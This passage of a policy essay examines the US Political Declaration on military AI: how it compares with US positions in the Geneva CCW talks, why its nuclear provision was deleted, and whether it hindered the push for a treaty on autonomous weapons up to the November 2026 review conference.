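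The State Department gave a similar answer in March 2023. A reporter from Breaking Defense had asked how the Declaration went beyond earlier statements, including a paper that the United States and five partners submitted in Geneva in 2022. The reporter suggested that senior review, auditability and safeguards against unintended behaviour were new. The department's written reply pointed almost entirely to the Declaration's broader scope. It said that the Geneva talks concern weapons, while the Declaration covers the development, deployment and use of AI across the armed forces. It called the two efforts complementary but independent.

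Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from a critic, Human Rights Watch. Its June 2026 briefing deals with software that helps people choose targets, not with autonomous weapons. It cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom a system called Lavender had nominated for attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender, because a person approves each strike. Measure G, on training people not to trust machines too readily, is aimed at such brief checks, though it sets no minimum for how long or thorough they must be.

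The Declaration's broad scope explains its general wording better than it explains the lack of a paragraph on autonomous weapons. The drafters could have added one, since they had already singled out high-consequence applications in measure C and, in the February version, nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch makes a related argument that "AI in the military domain" covers very different uses, which need different rules.

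The other reply is that international humanitarian law already forbids unlawful uses. Steene and Jenks note that its fundamental principles are customary law, so they bind every state, whatever treaties it has joined. The Declaration therefore did not need to repeat that attacking civilians is illegal, and it does not authorise any weapon that the law prohibits. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the Declaration "permits" whatever it fails to ban. It does not settle the main disagreement, because campaigners also want to ban weapons that an army could sometimes use lawfully, like the munition over an empty front line. They doubt that a machine can read human intentions, and they think it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for its mistakes.

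### Was it weaker than the American position in Geneva?

Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration a "significant step backwards" from what the United States had already accepted in the CCW, and the coalition was largely right about the wording.

The 2022 paper *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* came from Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Under its section on weapons "prohibited from use in all circumstances", states must not design autonomous weapons to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that would invariably be excessive, or to conduct attacks for which the human command would not be responsible. The paper also lists ways to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target, including limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. Stop Killer Robots complained that the Declaration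 lacked limits of this sort.

The same six states developed these ideas in *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The version of 13 March 2023 keeps the design prohibitions and the 2022 paper's rule that states develop autonomous weapons so that people can anticipate and control their effects as the law requires. During development, states should consider limits on targets, time and area. The articles also give more detail on the legal duties of commanders, who must intend to strike military objectives and must not use a weapon when they expect excessive civilian harm. Poland joined the sponsors of the May version, which *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes as covering the same broad subjects.

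The Declaration contains none of these prohibitions and does not mention limits on time or area. The *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the United States had joined at the United Nations that October, called for measures "such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints", but the Declaration supplies only principles and good practices.

The difference is smaller than the headings of the Geneva papers suggest. Their prohibitions mostly restate existing law, which already forbids states to use a weapon built to attack civilians. Under Article 7, the draft articles create no new legal obligation. Neither paper bans systems that target people or requires meaningful human control, and the limits on time and area are options for states to consider. The imaginary munition could comply with both papers, although its designers would have to think harder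 about where and for how long it operates.

The United States kept to its Geneva position after announcing the Declaration, and submitted the more detailed draft articles within a month. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists them again, with Estonia among the additional sponsors. But the Declaration, the text the United States promoted most widely, was weaker than the one it promoted in Geneva. More than fifty states endorsed the Declaration, and it could have included the design prohibitions with little legal consequence for any of them. The State Department's distinction between weapons and military AI in general explains why the two documents differ, but not why the broader one had to omit these rules.

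### The missing nuclear provision

The February text had one provision that came close to a red line. States were to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November text has no equivalent provision.

The drafters do not appear to have explained the removal publicly, and Steene and Jenks comment only on the provisions that survived. The deletion does not seem to reflect a change in American policy, since two months later Horowitz told CSIS that the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, required human involvement in such decisions. He added that Britain and France had made the same commitment with the United States in 2022, and invited other nuclear powers to follow. The drafters most likely removed the provision to attract more endorsers, though this is a guess.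 Most potential endorsers have no nuclear weapons, and a dispute over nuclear policy could have put some of them off a text mainly about other things.

Kahn regretted the gap and urged the nuclear powers to make a separate commitment, which she thought could be "an easy win". She was partly right, since Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would prohibit using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but according to the Arms Control Association it would not ban AI in nuclear targeting. The February 2023 provision was broader in one respect, because it also covered actions that inform the decision.

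### The objection that the Declaration restricts too much

Charles Dunlap had noticed a different problem with the nuclear provision. In *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI*, a February 2023 blog post, he pointed out that lawyers often read the mention of one thing as excluding others. Requiring human control over nuclear weapons might therefore imply that it was not needed elsewhere. Deleting the provision removed that implication, but it also removed the only passage in either version that required human control over a particular kind of decision.

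Dunlap's larger concern was that governments and the public would come to treat policy choices as law. He drew on an argument by two US Army lawyers, Charles Pede and Peter Hayden, that twenty years of counterinsurgency had accustomed people to tighter limits on force than the law requires. He feared that if the same happened with AI, American commanders could enter a major war under restrictions that their enemy ignored. He called the Declaration a useful starting point, but wanted the United States to state which of the Declaration's practices the law already required and to keep opposing a treaty.

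Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of armed conflict whom Dunlap quotes, worried about the reverse mistake, that states might see a legal duty, such as the review of new weapons, in a list of voluntary practices and conclude that it was voluntary too. He proposed adding a caveat that a listed norm may also be binding law. Human Rights Watch raised much the same concern in 2026, though unlike Dunlap it wants more law.

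The November text only partly deals with this. It states that military AI must comply with international law, but it does not separate the measures that reflect legal duties from those that go further, and it still lists legal reviews among the things states "should" do. Dunlap's fear of lost freedom on the battlefield has less support in the text. None of the ten measures stops a commander from using a lawful weapon, and the word "appropriate" leaves each government ample room to decide how much caution is feasible in a war.

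## Did the Declaration help or hinder a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Stop Killer Robots objected to what the Declaration left out and, more seriously, to the American motive behind it. In a statement printed in Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon's directive 'the most backwards position'* (2023), Ousman Noor, the coalition's government relations manager, called the Declaration "toxic" and an attempt to "radically undermine" the effort to establish a treaty, and advised states to "avoid it entirely". Dozens of governments endorsed it anyway, including some of the strongest supporters of a treaty. Their later conduct is a rough test of whether the Declaration drew support away from one.

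### The accusation of diversion

The Stop Killer Robots coalition objected partly to the Declaration's timing. The United States announced it a week before a conference in Costa Rica, where campaigners expected Latin American and Caribbean governments to call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The coalition counted more than 80 states that already wanted to negotiate new rules. It argued that the Geneva talks were deadlocked, that momentum was building elsewhere, and that the Declaration worked against that momentum.

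The timing of the announcement is weak evidence of a plan to hinder a treaty. Other governments organised the summit in The Hague, and it was an obvious place to announce a declaration on military AI. The announcement did not spoil the Costa Rica conference either. Two weeks later, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean had endorsed the conference's Belén Communiqué, which called for the "urgent negotiation" of a treaty with prohibitions and regulations.

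On the day of the announcement, Wareham said it was no time "to tinker with flawed political declarations". In a tweet that Gizmodo reproduced, she complained that the United States was pitching its proposal as an interim step after opposing new law for a decade. In Geneva she added that voluntary measures may appeal to countries that oppose new law but want to look as though they are "doing something". If she is right, the Declaration can do harm without a plot and without changing any government's mind, because it makes refusing a treaty less embarrassing. This is more plausible than Noor's version but harder to test, since few governments would admit to endorsing a text for that reason.

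### Supporting both

The November text's promise not to prejudice discussions in other forums answers part of the accusation, because endorsing states remain free to seek a treaty. But a government can still cite the Declaration when asked why it does not support one.

Kahn cites Cold War precedents that included both voluntary and binding measures, which suggests that the two kinds can reinforce each other. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body set up through the summits, favoured a layered approach in its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, in which different kinds of rules supplement one another. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, however, note that the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI lists the Declaration and REAIM among existing initiatives and also records the view that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the field and undermine more inclusive talks.

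Austria is the best example of a state that supported both the Declaration and a treaty. It has sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 and led the Declaration's working group on oversight. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement in Geneva for 42 states that were ready to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the experts' draft. The list of these states in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin includes Austria, the Dominican Republic, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain, all of which had endorsed the Declaration. Its example shows that the two positions are compatible, but because Austria was about the least likely state to lose interest in a treaty, the example is weak evidence of how the Declaration affected governments that were undecided in 2023.

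Some evidence also suggests that the wider subject of military AI did not take attention away from autonomous weapons. The secretary-general received submissions from 73 states when he asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, a year after the Declaration appeared, but from only 31 when he asked about other military AI in 2025. States evidently had more to contribute on autonomous weapons, though some may have skipped the second exercise for unrelated reasons.

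Campaigners now also want binding rules for at least some military AI that a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover. At the REAIM summit in February 2026, Elizabeth Minor of the Stop Killer Robots coalition said that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough and that the military AI discussed there must face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons. Defenders of the Declaration had justified making it voluntary partly because it covers this wider range of military AI.

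### Growing support for negotiations

Support for a treaty grew after the Declaration appeared. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 130 states have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument, up from the 80 or so the coalition counted in February 2023. Both figures come from campaigners, since Automated Decision Research is the coalition's monitoring arm. The 130 includes every state that has expressed support since monitoring began, so it may include some whose support has weakened.

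A narrower count includes only the states willing to start negotiations on the draft that the Geneva experts had been developing since 2024. It rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 by 4 September 2026, helped by a statement from the African members of the CCW. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. But some of the 76 had not explicitly said they wanted the result to be binding.

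Support for a binding instrument was also lower among the most active states. Of the 26 countries that Automated Decision Research identified as most active in the formal discussions of March 2026, 13 supported one, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

Support in the General Assembly has been similarly broad, with a few important opponents. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. The second, in 2024, led to two days of informal consultations in New York, and the United States voted for it. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, the United States voted against the third, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions. They think the change of administration partly explains the switch.

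The next vote took place in the Assembly's First Committee on 29 October 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states voted in favour, nine abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The number in favour had barely changed in a year, but the request was firmer. The 2025 resolution asked CCW members to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations", while the new one asked them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Neither phrase specifies a legally binding instrument, so these votes don't show that more than 160 governments want a treaty.

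### The cuts of September 2026

The Geneva experts finished their three-year mandate early on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed parts of their final report. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, affirms that complying with humanitarian law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

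But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changing provisions that most other states supported. The final version omits the earlier draft's references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only humanitarian law, while the earlier draft covered all international law. Human Rights Watch does not specify which state demanded which cut.

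The Declaration's measures address several of the deleted subjects, such as design, reliability and traceability. Yet the United States was among the states that weakened the draft in Geneva. It might have defended such language if the Declaration had served as an interim step toward firmer rules. This counts against the idea that the two tracks reinforced each other, at least in American policy, although by then a different administration was in charge and had let the Declaration process lapse.

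### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft binding protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the committee on the question, suggested a slower timetable that would also end in a draft protocol. According to Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, Norway wanted a strong mandate for "prohibitions and regulations" and Egypt wanted a fixed deadline.

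In a working paper of 4 November, the United States instead proposed five more years of expert work towards a nonbinding instrument, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It argued that states could adopt and update nonbinding rules more quickly as technology changed, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It also denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and said that autonomy could reduce the risk to civilians.

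The argument about speed has some force, since treaties are slow to amend, but it fits poorly with a request for five more years. The worry about separate regimes is also reasonable. A voluntary text adopted by all 128 CCW members would avoid that problem, but the Declaration did not, because it divided states into endorsers and non-endorsers.

| | Timetable | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-country proposal | 25 days, ending in 2027 | Draft protocol |
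| Schialer's draft mandate | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol |
| US working paper | Five more years | Nonbinding instrument |
| Agreed mandate | By 2028 | Instrument of undecided legal status |

Midway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, and the majority could not outvote them because the CCW works by consensus. The talks ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters dispatch in The Jerusalem Post, says the outcome was weakened by Russian opposition in particular.

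ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The word is ambiguous. Diplomats sometimes use it to mean drafting a treaty, and The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, said states had agreed to start drafting an instrument. But the word also appeared in the mandate of December 2021, which gave the experts ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, and which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) called vague.

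The new mandate goes further than its predecessors. Under the 2021 mandate, states were to elaborate possible measures, and under the 2023 mandate, they were to formulate elements of an instrument. They are now to elaborate the instrument itself, though they do not have to agree on one or make it binding. Treaty supporters got the end date Schialer wanted, but not the protocol. The United States avoided a commitment to binding rules, but it did not get the five years it wanted or a promise that the result would be voluntary.

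Officials were fairly positive about the outcome of the Geneva talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, told ABC News that it was a "significant achievement", but conceded that it could be seen as falling short, since the secretary-general had hoped for more by the end of 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry release that called it a significant step forward. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility".

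Campaigners were less impressed. The Brussels Times reports that Human Rights Watch found the result "disappointing". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said that states were putting the problem off for two more years. According to Løvold, the coalition had said beforehand that states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources". The governments that wanted a treaty accepted such a mandate anyway, presumably because the alternative was no mandate at all.

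### Did the Declaration make any difference?

The Declaration did not cause the deadlock in Geneva, which predated it. Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that the previous review conference ended in December 2021 without a conclusive agreement, after eight years of discussion, with Russia and the United States resisting a ban. The coalition itself called the talks deadlocked when the Declaration was launched. The talks then became somewhat more productive. CCW members agreed on the three-year mandate in November 2023, the same month that dozens of governments endorsed the revised Declaration.

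The American position does not seem to have depended on the Declaration either. The United States opposed a treaty before 2023, while it was promoting the Declaration, and after it stopped. In 2026 it offered a new nonbinding instrument as the alternative to a treaty. Russia, which never endorsed the Declaration, was at least as obstructive. Either country could block a consensus, so the result in November would probably have been the same even if a few smaller countries had changed their positions.

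None of this proves that the Declaration was harmless. Support for a treaty might have grown faster without it, and no one can test that. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, the secretary-general's 2026 deadline and years of campaigning all affected governments over the same period. For the same reason, it is hard to show that the Declaration helped. Austria and Spain already wanted binding rules before they endorsed it, so their later support for negotiations cannot be attributed to endorsing it.

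Critics can still argue that the Declaration gave reluctant states a respectable alternative to a treaty. The United States is the clearest example, since it launched a voluntary text while opposing a binding one, and Wareham's point about wanting to appear active fits it well. Britain, Japan and South Korea also endorsed the Declaration, but they are weaker examples because they were already cautious before it existed, having joined American proposals in Geneva based on existing law. Better evidence would be a government that had been moving towards a treaty, endorsed the Declaration, and then cited it as a reason to wait.

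There is better evidence that the Geneva talks held states back. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin observe that the three-year mandate made governments cautious in other forums while they waited for its outcome. In March 2023, Human Rights Watch had urged states to leave the CCW, which Wareham called a "convenient talk shop", and negotiate in a forum that decides by vote. Most preferred to stay, and the new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028.

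States that want a treaty could still move the negotiations to the General Assembly or outside the UN, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would test the diversion argument better than anything so far. In Geneva, a government can call for a treaty knowing that Russia or the United States will probably block it. Elsewhere, American allies that endorsed the Declaration would have to decide whether to join a treaty that the United States rejects.
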